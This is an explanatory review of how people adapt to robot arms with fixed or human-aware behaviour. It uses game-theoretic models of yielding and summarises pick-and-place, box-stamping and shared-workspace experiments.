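# How people adapt to robots with fixed behaviour, and when they learn to give way

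## How a person learns what a robot will do

When a person and a robot arm work at the same table, they sometimes reach for the same spot at the same time. If neither holds back, they collide, or an automatic safety stop halts the arm just before a collision and both lose time. If one waits, the other finishes sooner. Much of the research on human-robot interaction studies how a robot should predict what a person will do and plan around her. But people also predict robots, and they get better at it with practice. Someone who meets the same arm many times in a shift learns whether it will stop for her and times her reach accordingly.

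This matters most when the robot has fixed behaviour, meaning that it acts the same way whatever the person does. Such an arm may always take the contested spot, or always hold back until the spot is free. In both cases only the person can adjust. If the arm never yields, meaning that it never waits, slows or moves aside to let her go first, she may learn to yield herself, and then the arm works at full speed while she stands by. This is a learning effect, a change in a person's behaviour or results that comes from repeating a task. Learning effects can also occur when the person and the robot are not competing. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a three-week study of blind people walking with a guide robot, one participant learned to wait whenever the robot stopped. She had come to recognise its small corrective movements as a search for a way round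 an obstacle.

### One table, two stable outcomes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, describes the contested spot compactly. Suppose the person and the arm each decide, at the same time, whether to go or wait. A reach takes 4 seconds if the other waits. If both go, both must stop, back off and start again, which takes 14 seconds. Waiting and then reaching takes 7 seconds. These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both.

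| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes** | 14 s each | person 4 s, robot 7 s |
| **Person waits** | person 7 s, robot 4 s | 7 s each |

A best response is the action that serves one party best, given what it expects the other to do. If the person expects the robot to go, her best response is to wait, which takes her 7 seconds instead of 14. If she expects it to wait, her best response is to go. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither party gains by changing its own action alone. The two equilibria in the table are the person going while the robot waits and the robot going while the person waits. Both going is unstable because either party would save 7 seconds by waiting, and both waiting is unstable because either would save 3 seconds by going. The two equilibria take the same combined time, 11 seconds, and differ only in which party takes 3 seconds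 longer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same structure with two arms that have to move a red and a black block. One equilibrium lets the first arm reach its goal sooner, and the other favours the second arm. If each arm acts on the equilibrium that favours it, they are likely to collide.

Economists call this kind of game Chicken. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), uses it to describe two countries that must each decide whether to mobilise over a disputed territory, and notes that such games have a third equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. In that equilibrium, each party at the table would go with probability 0.3 and take 7 seconds on average, and the two would clash on 9 trials in 100. Once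 it is settled which party goes first, the party that always waits does no worse than this, and the other saves 3 seconds a trial.

One side can settle who waits by being unable to wait. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by worsening its own options, as a general does by burning the bridges behind his troops. The tactic works only if the commitment is hard to reverse, and it does harm if both sides make incompatible commitments. An arm whose program contains no instruction to yield has made such a commitment, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. Once the person knows this, waiting is her best response, and the arm gets its 4-second outcome. Until then, she may keep reaching, in which case both get the 14-second outcome.

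A Stackelberg game models this advantage. A leader acts first, and a follower chooses a best response. If a robot arm leads and goes, the person waits and the arm takes 4 seconds. If the arm waits, she goes and the arm takes 7, so the arm chooses to go. If the person led, she would go and take 4 seconds instead. Researchers often assume this order of moves for convenience. Sagheb and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, assume it for an autonomous car while acknowledging that people and robots actually act simultaneously. In their lane-merging experiments, the car's influence on drivers weakened over repeated interactions.

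Some evidence suggests that people come close to choosing best responses when the feedback is clear. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as small as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on a hidden action by a machine with a different goal. When the machine adjusted very slowly, play settled around the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted very fast, play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, because a machine that responds to every move at once acts as a follower. This suited the person better. In the third experiment, the machine changed its policy, the rule linking its action to the person's, in whatever direction improved its own outcome. Play then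 drifted to the machine's best outcome, which was worse for the person, even though people were still responding well to each policy they faced. The bar showed participants exactly how well they were doing at every instant, which is clearer feedback than people get at a workbench.

### Learning by counting

To choose a best response to a robot, a person must first form an expectation of what it will do. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a simple learning rule called fictitious play. The person starts with a few imagined observations of the robot's actions, adds one for each action she sees, and treats each action's share of the total as its probability. She then picks the best response to those probabilities.

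Let p be the person's estimate of the probability that the arm will go. Going takes her 4 seconds if the arm doesn't go and 14 if it does, an average of 4 + 10p. Waiting takes 7 seconds, so she goes only when p is below 0.3.

She starts with 1 imagined "go" and 4 imagined "waits", so p = 1/5 = 0.2. She expects going to take 6 seconds, so she reaches. The arm always goes, so it reaches too, and the clash takes 14 seconds. Her count is now 2 "goes" and 4 "waits", so p rises to 1/3. She now expects going to take 7.33 seconds, which is longer than waiting, so she waits. Every later trial adds another "go", so she keeps waiting. Over ten trials she spends 14 + 9 × 7 = 77 seconds and the arm spends 14 + 9 × 4 = 50 seconds. If they had taken turns, each would have spent 55 seconds.

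Suppose instead that the arm always waits and she starts out warier, with 2 "goes" and 3 "waits", so p = 0.4. She waits on the first trial and sees the arm hold back, which lowers p to 2/6. This is still above 0.3, so she waits again. After the second trial p is 2/7, or about 0.29, and she starts to go first. Over ten trials she spends 46 seconds and the arm 70. She learned in the same way in both cases, but yielded to the earlier robot and took advantage of this one. Only the robot and a small amount of initial caution differed.

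How fast she changes depends on how sure she was. With 10 imagined "goes" and 40 "waits", p is again 0.2, but she needs eight clashes before she gives up reaching. The length of a clash matters too. In general she goes when p is below the extra time waiting takes divided by the extra time a clash takes, here 3/10. If a clash took 34 seconds, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and she would have waited from the first trial. People may therefore give way to a large or frightening arm without having learned anything about what it will do.

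Fictitious play assumes that the other party's habits are stable. This is true of a robot with fixed behaviour, so its behaviour is easy to learn. Two parties that both learn this way can fail to coordinate. If the arm also counted, starting from the same 1 and 4, both would go on the first trial, wait on the second and go again on the third.

Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, object that under the exact rule a tiny change in belief can flip behaviour completely, whereas people in experiments choose with a good deal of noise. A smoother version of the rule makes the better action more likely, but not certain. If a one-second advantage makes an action about 2.7 times as likely as its alternative, the person in the first example would reach 73% of the time at p = 0.2, 42% after one clash, and about 5% once she had seen the arm go five times.

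People also tend to give recent events more weight. In one experiment that Fudenberg and Levine describe, participants seemed to rely mostly on the last two observations even after about 20 rounds. A person who gave every trial equal weight would change her expectations much more slowly. After 20 trials with a robot arm that always went, she would have to see it wait 46 times before she reached again.

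Roboticists have built related models of the person into their robots. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a table-clearing task in which the robot leads, and the person has a set chance of learning what each robot action leads to after seeing it. Person and robot share one reward, so anything she learns helps both. At the contested spot, her learning spares her a clash and gives the arm the better outcome. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, deal with rival goals. Their controller for a merging car tracks where a driver places the car on a scale from assertive (it takes the contested space and expects her to yield) to defensive (it gives up the space). The estimate changes slowly across meetings, while the driver's moment-to-moment choices can change quickly.

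### When the robot changes and the person does not

Suppose that, after weeks of this, an engineer replaces the arm's program with a human-aware version that senses the person, gives way if she reaches, and goes ahead if she holds back. She has already stopped reaching, so on every trial she waits, the arm goes, and she adds another "go" to her count. Because she always waits, she can't tell an arm that ignores her from one that goes because she is waiting, and she continues to take 7 seconds when she could now finish in 4.

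Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to her beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them, although her beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong. The person is right that the arm will go, but she is wrong about what it would do if she reached, and she can't find out by waiting. Her mistake can persist only if the arm reacts to her. If the engineer had installed a program that always waits, she would see the arm hesitate and would eventually adjust.

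She could find out by trying. Suppose 20 trials remain and she thinks the chance that the arm now gives way is q. If she reaches once, she loses 7 seconds if it doesn't give way, and saves 3 seconds on each of the 20 trials if it does. Trying is worthwhile when 60q is greater than 7(1 − q), or when q is above about 0.10. With only one trial left, q would have to exceed 0.7. The more future trials she takes into account, the more reason she has to try. But a person who fears a bruised hand, rather than the loss of 7 seconds, may reasonably never try.

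A person who has learned to go first will find out at the next clash if the arm has stopped giving way. She too may not know what the arm would do if she behaved differently, but that doesn't hurt her as long as she keeps getting the spot. A habit of yielding, however, can keep putting a person at a disadvantage without anyone noticing.

### Measuring who pays

Experimenters usually time each party from start to finish and also record the total time until both are done. The total can hide which party gave way. In the example, it is 7 seconds in either equilibrium, and only the separate times show that one party took 4 seconds and the other 7. Idle time, during which a party is held up and does no work, measures the delay more precisely, since the party that waits is idle for 3 of its 7 seconds. However, it can miss subtler forms of yielding, because a person who slows her reach or takes a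 longer path is never strictly idle.

The number of safety stops may fall because the robot has become better at avoiding people, or because people have learned to keep clear of a robot that has not changed. Bansal and colleagues recorded both stops and completion times, and gave a stop no time penalty so that one measure would not affect the other. In their small pilot, stops became rarer as people gained experience with robots whose behaviour was more or less fixed. This result is one source of the idea that people learn to wait. Researchers often add a questionnaire, because two people who wait equally long may feel differently about it. Mun and colleagues, for instance, asked drivers about comfort, trust and how well they could anticipate the car.

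All of these measures are sensitive to the order in which a participant meets the robots. If the person who starts at 1 and 4 does six trials with an arm that always goes, her count becomes 7 to 4. If she then meets an arm that always waits, and carries her count over, she needs 13 trials before she will go first, so she waits throughout a second round of six. If she had met the waiting arm first, she would have gone ahead of it from the first trial. An experimenter who used only one order could conclude either that a defensive robot makes people hesitate or that it makes them bold, depending on which order it was.

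The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which the experimenter spreads participants evenly over the possible orders so that each robot comes first, in the middle and last equally often. With three robots, there are six possible orders. Mun and colleagues had 30 people drive 20 merges against each of three controllers in fully counterbalanced order. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports a walking study that instead randomised the order of both the robot's behaviours and the goals over each person's 12 trials. Participants also did a short familiarisation trial, which the analysis left out. Such practice keeps researchers from mistaking people's growing ease with the equipment for adaptation to the robot.

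Counterbalancing spreads what people carry over from one robot to the next across the conditions, but it does not remove it, and with only a handful of participants it may spread it unevenly. Averages over a whole round also obscure how someone learns to yield, which is visible only when the trials are read in sequence. In the first example, the person's average over ten trials is 7.7 seconds, but the first trial was a 14-second clash and the nine that followed were 7-second waits.

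## A pick-and-place experiment in which people learned to wait

The pilot in which safety stops became rarer with practice was part of a wider project by Bansal and colleagues. They were building a planner, the program that chooses a robot's movements, for robots that share a space with people but have separate goals. They call such situations parallel play, a term psychologists use for small children playing side by side but not together. Two shoppers pushing trolleys round the same shop, or two drivers at a junction, are not trying to help or beat each other, but they can hold each other up.

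In the experiments, two jointed arms moved over a flat surface in a computer simulation. Each arm had to pick up its own object and carry it to its own destination, and the two could get in each other's way. The planner controlled one arm, and a person with a gamepad, or a program standing in for a person, controlled the other. The hypothesis was that a robot that inferred its partner's preferences would have fewer near-collisions than one that pushed ahead, but with real people, the robot that inferred preferences had the most near-collisions.

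### How the planner chooses a movement

The planner first generates eight plans for each arm, seven of which are routes to the goal and one of which is to stay still. It finds the routes by growing a tree of random movements from the arm's current position. It then simulates all 64 pairings of a robot plan with a person plan, and scores each pairing for each party by the time that party's arm takes to reach its goal, or infinity if the arms collide. The planner assumes that the person scores the pairings in the same way. A third party would raise the number of combinations to 512, so the method suits encounters between two parties.

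Next, the planner looks for pairs that are Nash equilibria. The table shows a cut-down case with two routes each and invented times.

| | Robot takes short route | Robot takes detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes short route** | collision | person 5 s, robot 9 s |
| **Person takes detour** | person 8 s, robot 6 s | person 8 s, robot 9 s |

The two pairs of routes in which only one party takes the detour are equilibria. If the person takes the short route and the robot the detour, the robot could save time only by switching to the short route, where the arms would collide. An equilibrium always exists as long as the robot has some route to its goal. For example, if the robot takes its fastest route and the person takes the fastest route that avoids it, neither can do better by changing alone.

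Some equilibria are bad for both parties. For example, each arm may take a slow route only because the other's slow route blocks its fast one. The planner discards any equilibrium if another would be faster for both. Those that remain are Pareto-optimal, meaning that switching from one to another speeds up one party only by delaying the other.

The planner chooses among the equilibria by multiplying two weights. One represents a social norm, here that whoever has the shortest clear run to the goal goes first. (At a four-way stop, the norm might be that drivers leave in the order they arrived.) This weight is proportional to e^(−50m), where m is the smaller of the two costs in an equilibrium. In the table, m is 5 when the person goes first and 6 when the robot does, so the norm favours the person.

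The other weight accounts for partners who ignore the norm, such as an aggressive driver who crosses first and expects everyone else to adapt. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person has one of two personalities, settling on equilibria that favour either herself or the robot. The planner initially gives both equal probability. As the arms move, it measures the distance d between their path so far and the path each original equilibrium would have produced, and weights that equilibrium in proportion to e^(−10d). If the person seems to be going first, the planner raises the probability that she settles on equilibria favouring her, then divides that probability equally among the current equilibria that do.

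Finally, the planner picks the equilibrium with the highest combined weight and carries out the robot's part of it for a short time. It then makes new plans and repeats the cycle until the robot has finished.

The constants 50 and 10 determine how readily the robot departs from the norm. When there is one equilibrium of each kind, as in the table, the robot departs from the norm only if the path so far fits the other equilibrium better by more than five times the difference in m. For the table, that margin is 5, in whatever units the program uses for distance. The path includes the robot's own arm, so if the robot has already started towards the contested spot, its movement counts as evidence that the partner will let it through.

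The estimate uses only movement since the task began, and the paper describes no memory that carries over between trials. By the sixth trial, a person can draw on five earlier ones, but the robot's estimate starts over each time.

The conference Robotics: Science and Systems published anonymous reviews alongside the paper by Bansal, Xu and colleagues. One reviewer noted that the planner lacks the option to wait briefly and then go, a typical human way of sharing space. The robot can approximate this only by choosing to stay still and then choosing differently when it replans. Another reviewer objected that the planner treats each encounter as a single game, although the same two parties meet repeatedly. Repeated games have many more equilibria, including some in which the two take turns getting their preferred outcome.

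### Robots that give way, push ahead or adjust

Bansal and colleagues compared the full planner, which they call Bayes-Nash, with simpler robots that use parts of it. The Defensive robot assumes that the person will take whichever route to her goal is worst for the robot, and picks the plan with the least bad worst case. In the table, its short route could end in a collision, while its detour takes 9 seconds whatever she does, so it takes the detour. When the person has seven possible routes, the robot often finds no safe route and waits until she has finished.

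The Selfish-Nash robot is assertive. It picks the equilibrium that is fastest for itself, which in the table means taking the short route and leaving the detour to the person. It also works out a route for her and assumes she will take one that avoids the robot. It usually acts as it would if it ignored her, because its fastest route belongs to an equilibrium whenever she has some way of keeping clear. But if she is already in the way and none of her plans would avoid a collision, the robot has to choose a different plan.

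The paper describes both robots as having "somewhat fixed" behaviour. Their movements can vary with the position of the person's arm, but neither robot revises its view of who should go first. Bayes-Nash does revise it, which makes it a human-aware robot. A fourth version, Norm-Nash, follows the norm without estimating personality and appears only in simulation.

### Simulated partners

The first experiment had 30 trials with randomly placed objects. In each trial, the robot met a simulated partner randomly chosen to be defensive, selfish or norm-following. The Defensive robot had the fewest safety stops but was the slowest. Selfish-Nash was much faster but had the most stops. Bayes-Nash was slightly faster than Selfish-Nash and had the second-fewest stops.

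In these trials, Bayes-Nash had less than half as many collisions as the best of the simpler robots and took less time, which is the abstract's main claim. A conference reviewer asked for the claim to be qualified because the result with people was different. The simulated partners could not learn from one trial to the next, so a selfish partner that clashed with the Selfish-Nash robot was just as likely to clash with it again.

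### Two people, then a person and a robot

A small pilot with four participants, in which people controlled both arms, provided a comparison with human behaviour. One person acted naturally throughout and did not know the other's instructions. The other did one trial naturally, one selfishly and one defensively. The two were not allowed to speak.

The total time was about the same whether the second person was selfish or defensive. The defensive person took much longer than the selfish one to finish her own task, and the selfish person triggered more safety stops. The game of the contested spot would predict this.

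In the main pilot, six people from a university campus each worked with all three robots. They could move their arm in eight directions, sending up to ten commands a second. They practised with the gamepad until they felt comfortable, then did a round of six trials with each robot, for a total of 108 trials, or 36 per robot. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the robots and told participants that they might meet different robots, but not how the robots would behave.

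The Defensive robot and its partner took 36.2% longer to complete the whole task than the Selfish-Nash robot and its partner. Yet people finished their own part fastest with the Defensive robot, so the robot's part accounted for all of the extra time. A defensive robot need not add this much time. In the pilot with two people, the defensive person did not lengthen the total time, perhaps because she held back only where the paths met. If a robot stays still until its partner has finished everything, the two jobs happen one after the other instead of overlapping.

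Bayes-Nash was about as fast overall as Selfish-Nash and as two people acting naturally, and it was faster than the Defensive robot, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that it would have fewer collisions than Selfish-Nash, but it had the most safety stops of the three robots, while the other two had similarly few. All three had far fewer stops with people than with simulated partners. The drop was especially large for Selfish-Nash, which had the most stops of any robot in simulation.

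To see why, the researchers looked at how the stops changed over the six trials. The stops fell with the Defensive and Selfish-Nash robots, but with Bayes-Nash they rose at first and then levelled off.

The graph that shows this presumably plots a running average, since its caption describes cumulative stops averaged over the trials and a cumulative count can't fall. A running average changes more smoothly than the behaviour behind it. If people had two stops on the first trial and none after that, the running average would be 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.33, which looks like gradual learning even though the stops ended after the first trial. The level stretch for Bayes-Nash is more informative, because a running average stays level only if new stops keep occurring at the same rate.

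### Whether people learned to wait

The paper attributes the drop in stops to learning. People adapted to two predictable robots, and learned to begin by waiting for the one that always headed for its goal. The paper likens this to an earlier driving study in which a robot car directly influenced what people did.

The researchers also suggest a second explanation, based on speed. The two arms had the same top speed, but the program could act faster than a person pressing buttons. After a couple of trials with Selfish-Nash, people may have learned to wait because they realised it was easier to let the robot go first. Slowing the robot down would remove its advantage if people wait because it always gets there before them, but it would not change their habit if they wait because the robot never yields. The researchers wrote that they would need further experiments to separate the two explanations.

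Learning to wait can't explain the fall in stops with the Defensive robot, because the best response to that robot is to go first. People may have learned to take the direct route and finish before the robot moved. They may also have got better at steering, but that should have reduced stops with Bayes-Nash too, and it didn't. This difference is the best evidence in the pilot that predictability mattered, though it doesn't show which part of the robot's behaviour people had learned to predict.

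The Bayes-Nash planner may also have caused some of the stops. It could revise its decision about who should go first while the person was revising hers, like two people who keep stepping to the same side in a corridor. One reviewer asked whether people and robots reach an equilibrium when both can adapt, and whether the planner could detect one if they did. The reviewer thought the results indicated that it could not.

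A count of safety stops doesn't show who yielded, and it also falls if the person finds a path that avoids the robot's. Completion times help a little, since people finished sooner with the Defensive robot than with Selfish-Nash, but the times are averages over whole rounds. If people learned to wait for Selfish-Nash, they should have started later, or reached the contested area second more often, as the trials went on. Recording who entered that area first on each trial would have tested this directly.

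The incentive to wait was also weaker than it would be at a real workbench, because participants could not be hurt and a safety stop carried no time penalty. After a clash, they lost only the time needed to get clear. If that is less than the time spent waiting, a person saves no time by waiting, even for an arm that she knows will always go. Participants may still have disliked being stopped, or found it awkward to steer round the other arm.

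The objects also stayed in the same places, so people could have memorised a movement that worked for one layout rather than learned a rule such as "this robot goes first". If the objects moved, people who had only memorised the movement would have to start again instead of applying the rule at once. Because the layout was fixed, the norm probably also favoured the same party at the start of every trial, so the pilot shows little about what people do when the advantage shifts from one party to the other.

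In a later study by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, 96 people played 3,456 encounters on a computer, with one player controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds. The player who started with an advantage tended to go first while the other yielded, which supports a norm like the one in the planner. But the vehicle was more likely to go first even when neither player started with an advantage. The researchers attribute this to the collision penalties, since the vehicle's player lost 100 points in a collision and the pedestrian's player lost 150.

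Bayes-Nash can't represent such a difference, because it assigns both parties an infinite penalty for a collision. A person beside a real robot arm has more to lose in a collision, so she may yield even when she is nearer to her goal and has no experience of the robot. Yang and colleagues changed the pairings and didn't tell players whom they were facing, to limit what players could learn about one another. Their results describe how people behave before they know a partner's habits, so showing that people have learned to wait requires evidence of a change from that starting point.

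With only six participants, Bansal and colleagues could not run significance tests on the human experiments, so they reported the results as descriptive. A simple sign test on whether each person's stops fell would have given a p-value of 0.03 if all six people had changed in the same direction, and 0.22 if five had improved and one had not. Counterbalancing is also limited with six people, because even a full set of orders leaves only one person for each, and nobody could tell an effect of the order from a difference between people.

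The practice session covered the controls but not how the robots behaved, which was the right choice for a study of learning. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), participants could approach and move away from an industrial arm for as long as they wanted before an assembly task, because real operators work with the same robot regularly. This familiarisation reduces surprise, but it would also hide the first few encounters, when much of the learning may take place. Six trials are enough to capture those encounters but too few to show whether people keep the habits they form.

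### Whether predictability is worth having

The researchers thought that people's adaptation had improved performance, but they called it "questionable" whether fixed behaviour would be desirable in a real robot collaborator. Selfish-Nash shortened the total time compared with the Defensive robot, but the people working with it took longer over their own part. The researchers gave participants a survey after each round and open-ended questions at the end, but the paper reports none of the answers, so it is unclear whether the six people minded.

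A robot that doesn't adapt isn't always easy to learn, either. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports an experiment in which people played eight consecutive rounds with each of several robot policies. One policy did not adapt to what people did spontaneously, and they struggled to find any behaviour that would make it respond appropriately. In the pick-and-place task, people only had to wait or go, so the solution was obvious once they had noticed the pattern. Where the right response is harder to guess, people may just get stuck if the robot doesn't adapt.

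In the same experiment, participants said for each policy whether they had adapted to the robot, the robot had adapted to them, both had adapted or neither had. Asking this would have been useful in the pick-and-place pilot too. The researchers also suggest that a robot may seem indecisive if it expects people to behave too erratically. Something similar could explain why people had trouble with Bayes-Nash, which kept both equilibria open until the movement determined which one occurred.

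An adaptive robot can still be predictable. In the encounters Yang and colleagues studied, the best-coordinated pairs made it clear early who would go first, while in encounters that ended in a collision, the outcome stayed uncertain until late. The researchers then designed an artificial player to make the order clear early, respect the other side's advantage, and prefer that one party claim priority while the other yields. Playing live against people, it scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did. The problem with Bayes-Nash may therefore be more that it takes too long to commit than that it adapts to the person.

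### The larger study

Bansal and colleagues planned a larger study with people, but neither it nor an independent replication seems to have appeared. A co-author's project page, *Human-Robot Collaboration*, lists a workshop paper from 2021 and a journal article from 2022 on the same planner, and nothing later. The page says that the Bayesian approach can significantly reduce collisions, but doesn't mention that it had the most safety stops with real people. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Shray Bansal* (2023) lists four thesis contributions, none of which is a larger version of the pilot. The last concerns artificial agents that learn to coordinate in a cooking game.

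A related study with a real arm did have enough participants for significance tests. In *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams*, Bansal, Newbury and colleagues (2020) seated people across a table from a robot arm. The person and the robot each had to bring their own coloured blocks back to their own edge of the table. One version of the robot moved only its own blocks. The other sometimes moved one of the person's blocks closer to her so that she would not have to reach across the robot's path later.

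The researchers recruited 18 people and analysed the results of 16. In the harder layout, where the person's and the robot's blocks lay in the same area, the supportive robot had significantly fewer safety stops, and people rated it the better coworker. In the easier layout, they had no preference. People did not finish significantly sooner with the supportive robot, and they were idle for a larger share of the time. This idle time was not a sign of yielding, because a person who finished a move early had to wait for the robot to finish its own before either could start the next.

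This study can't show whether people learn to wait, because each person did only one trial with each combination of robot and layout, and the harder layout always came second. But it avoids the speed problem in the gamepad pilot, because the researchers slightly delayed people to match the slower arm, whose speed they had limited for safety. The study also shows that a robot can reduce safety stops by moving blocks out of the contested area instead of leaving the person to keep clear. The supportive robot did this, and it took 209 seconds on average to finish, compared with 163 for the robot that moved only its own blocks.

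## Robot arms at a shared table: who does the waiting

That supportive robot gave up some of its own time to save its partner a delay. Other experiments have measured the same trade-off by comparing arms that follow a fixed plan with human-aware ones. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the most detailed. Four boxes, each with a ribbon underneath, stood in a row between a person and HERB, a two-armed robot. The person had to tie a bow round every box, the robot had to stamp the top of every box with a marker, and both could take the boxes in any order. But tying a bow was awkward while the robot's hand was on the same box, so whoever came to a box second had a reason to wait or to work on another.

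### Stamping boxes while someone ties ribbons

The researchers programmed the robot in three ways. The fixed version picked a random order for the four boxes at the start and kept to it, wherever the person's hands were. The second version used a common approach called predict-then-act. It tracked the person's hand with a depth camera and calculated how likely she was to choose each box next. Once one box reached a probability of 50%, the robot chose a different box and stamped it without checking whether she had changed her mind.

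The third version adapted continually, without waiting for a firm prediction. For each box the person might be heading for, it estimated how far its own hand had to go to reach a box she would leave free. It averaged those distances, weighted by the probability of each choice, and made the movement that reduced the average most. It repeated this calculation 50 times a second.

Suppose her hand is moving between the first two boxes, so that each has a 40% chance of being her goal and each of the other two has a 10% chance. No box has reached 50%, so the predict-then-act robot stays where it is. The continually adapting robot already moves towards the third and fourth boxes, because at least one of them will be free whatever she does. Its calculation treats her goal as unknown but fixed. Javdani and colleagues assumed that she would not change her plans in response to the robot, so the robot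 had to do all the adapting.

They recruited 28 people and analysed the results of 26, excluding two who had not followed the directions. Each person did one trial with each robot, in counterbalanced order, and rated each robot for safety and teamwork on a seven-point scale.

| | Robot's own time | Total time | Trials with a collision | Rating without a collision | Rating with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
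| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Continually adapting | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 | 5.3 | – |

The fixed robot finished its own part 18 seconds sooner than the continually adapting one, and the human-robot pair finished about 7 seconds sooner. People were idle for an average of 1.62 seconds with the fixed robot and 0.46 seconds with the adapting one. The researchers counted people as idle when their hands were still while the robot was working, for instance when they were waiting for it to stamp a box so they could tie the bow. The time people took to do their own part did not differ significantly between the robots.

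A second or so is not much in a task that takes a minute. The standard deviation of idle time with the fixed robot was 2.1 seconds, larger than the average, so a few people probably waited for several seconds while many hardly waited at all. Others may have turned to a box they had meant to leave until later.

The idle times also seem to leave out waiting at the end of the task. People generally finished before the adapting robot did. If their own part took about as long as it did with the fixed robot, they waited at least 7 seconds while the adapting robot stamped its last boxes. So the adapting robot may have moved much of the person's waiting from the middle of the job to the end. This helps if the person can start on something else, but not if their next job needs all four boxes.

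Slower arm movement, as well as yielding, contributed to the extra 7 seconds. The continually adapting robot used the researchers' own simpler planning method, which moved the arm more slowly than the established program used by the fixed and predict-then-act robots. Those two can be compared more directly because they shared a program. Waiting for a prediction delayed the robot by 10 seconds but lengthened the whole task by only 2, because the person was usually still tying ribbons when the fixed robot finished. When the person is slower than the robot, the robot can wait a good deal before it delays the task.

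Collisions affected people's ratings more than whether the robot adapted to them. The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's, so the two did not necessarily touch. Ratings were significantly lower after trials with a collision, but after controlling for collisions, the researchers found no significant difference between the robots. People who had no collision with the fixed robot gave it 5.6, slightly more than the adapting robot's 5.3. Averaged over all trials, the fixed robot's rating was about 5.1. People evidently didn't mark the fixed robot down for ignoring them as long as it kept out of their way.

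The study shows who waits when the robot's plan is fixed, but not whether people learn to wait. Each person met the fixed robot only once, and its order was random, so there was no sequence to memorise. People could still have noticed, after a box or two, that the arm wouldn't turn aside for them. To find out whether they did, the researchers would have had to compare the later boxes with the earlier ones, or bring people back for more trials, as in the pick-and-place pilot.

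### When human-aware motion saves time

A robot arm that plans its movements around people can speed up a shared task. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work with a robot that did this and with one that took the shortest path. With the human-aware robot, people completed the task 5.57% faster and the person and robot stayed 15.1% further apart. The two also spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously, a common measure of how well their work fits together. People felt safer and more comfortable with the human-aware robot, and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

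The person's idle time fell by only 2.96%, while the robot's fell by 17.3%, so the shortest path had apparently been delaying the robot itself. In the thesis that describes the experiment, Lasota (2014) also developed a safety system that calculates the distance between person and robot from a constantly updated virtual model of the workspace. If such a system slows or stops an arm whenever someone comes close, an arm that takes the shortest path will be interrupted repeatedly. The fixed robot at the gift-wrapping table carried out its sequence regardless. A robot that ignores people saves time only if no safeguard makes it stop for them, and most industrial arms have such a safeguard.

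Each of Lasota and Shah's participants worked with both kinds of motion. The gains are averages, so they don't show whether habits carried over from one kind to the other, or whether people gave the robot more room as they got used to its shortest-path motion.

In a later experiment, Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) asked 18 people to work on one task while a robot worked on another in an overlapping space. Their human-aware planner weighed several aims at once, and its movements took longer than those of planners that considered only the distance from the person or only the shortest path. Human-aware planning can therefore save or add time, depending on how often the simpler robot would have had to stop and how much slower the careful movements are.

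A fixed arm can also make people work harder even when they don't have to wait for it. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* describes earlier research in which people working beside a faster arm felt that they had to hurry to keep up. Its own experiment compared a non-adaptive arm with one that adjusted its speed and movements to how near the operator was. People reported a lower mental workload with the adaptive arm, and measurements of their pupils also suggested a lower workload.

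### Why a robot that reacts can be harder to work with

In the studies so far, people were at least as comfortable with a robot that took account of them as with one that didn't. But such a robot can also get in a person's way. In *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Pandya, Wang and colleagues (2023) recruited 22 people to collect diamonds on a computer screen alongside a virtual robot, and analysed the results of 21. Each person controlled a figure on the screen by moving their hand, which a camera tracked. The person and the robot shared one score and had to avoid colliding. Each person played four 45-second games with each of three robots, in random order.

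The naive robot always went for the diamond nearest to it. The reactive robot estimated which diamond the person wanted and went for the nearest of the others. The proactive robot predicted how the person would respond to its own choice. It normally tried not to disturb their plan, but if they seemed undecided, it deliberately tried to lead them with its choice.

People hesitated before reaching for a diamond for an average of 0.87 seconds with the proactive robot, 0.95 seconds with the naive one and 1.2 seconds with the reactive one. The difference between the proactive and reactive robots was significant. Together, the person and robot collected an average of 18.9 diamonds when the robot was naive, 17.1 when it was proactive and 15.2 when it was reactive.

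Pandya and colleagues had not expected people to do so well with the naive robot. They attribute this to its choices being easy to predict, which let people quickly pick something else. A person who can see which diamond is nearest to the robot knows at once which one to avoid. The reactive robot's choice depends on its prediction of what she will do, which is based on how she has moved so far, so she has to start moving before she can tell where it will go.

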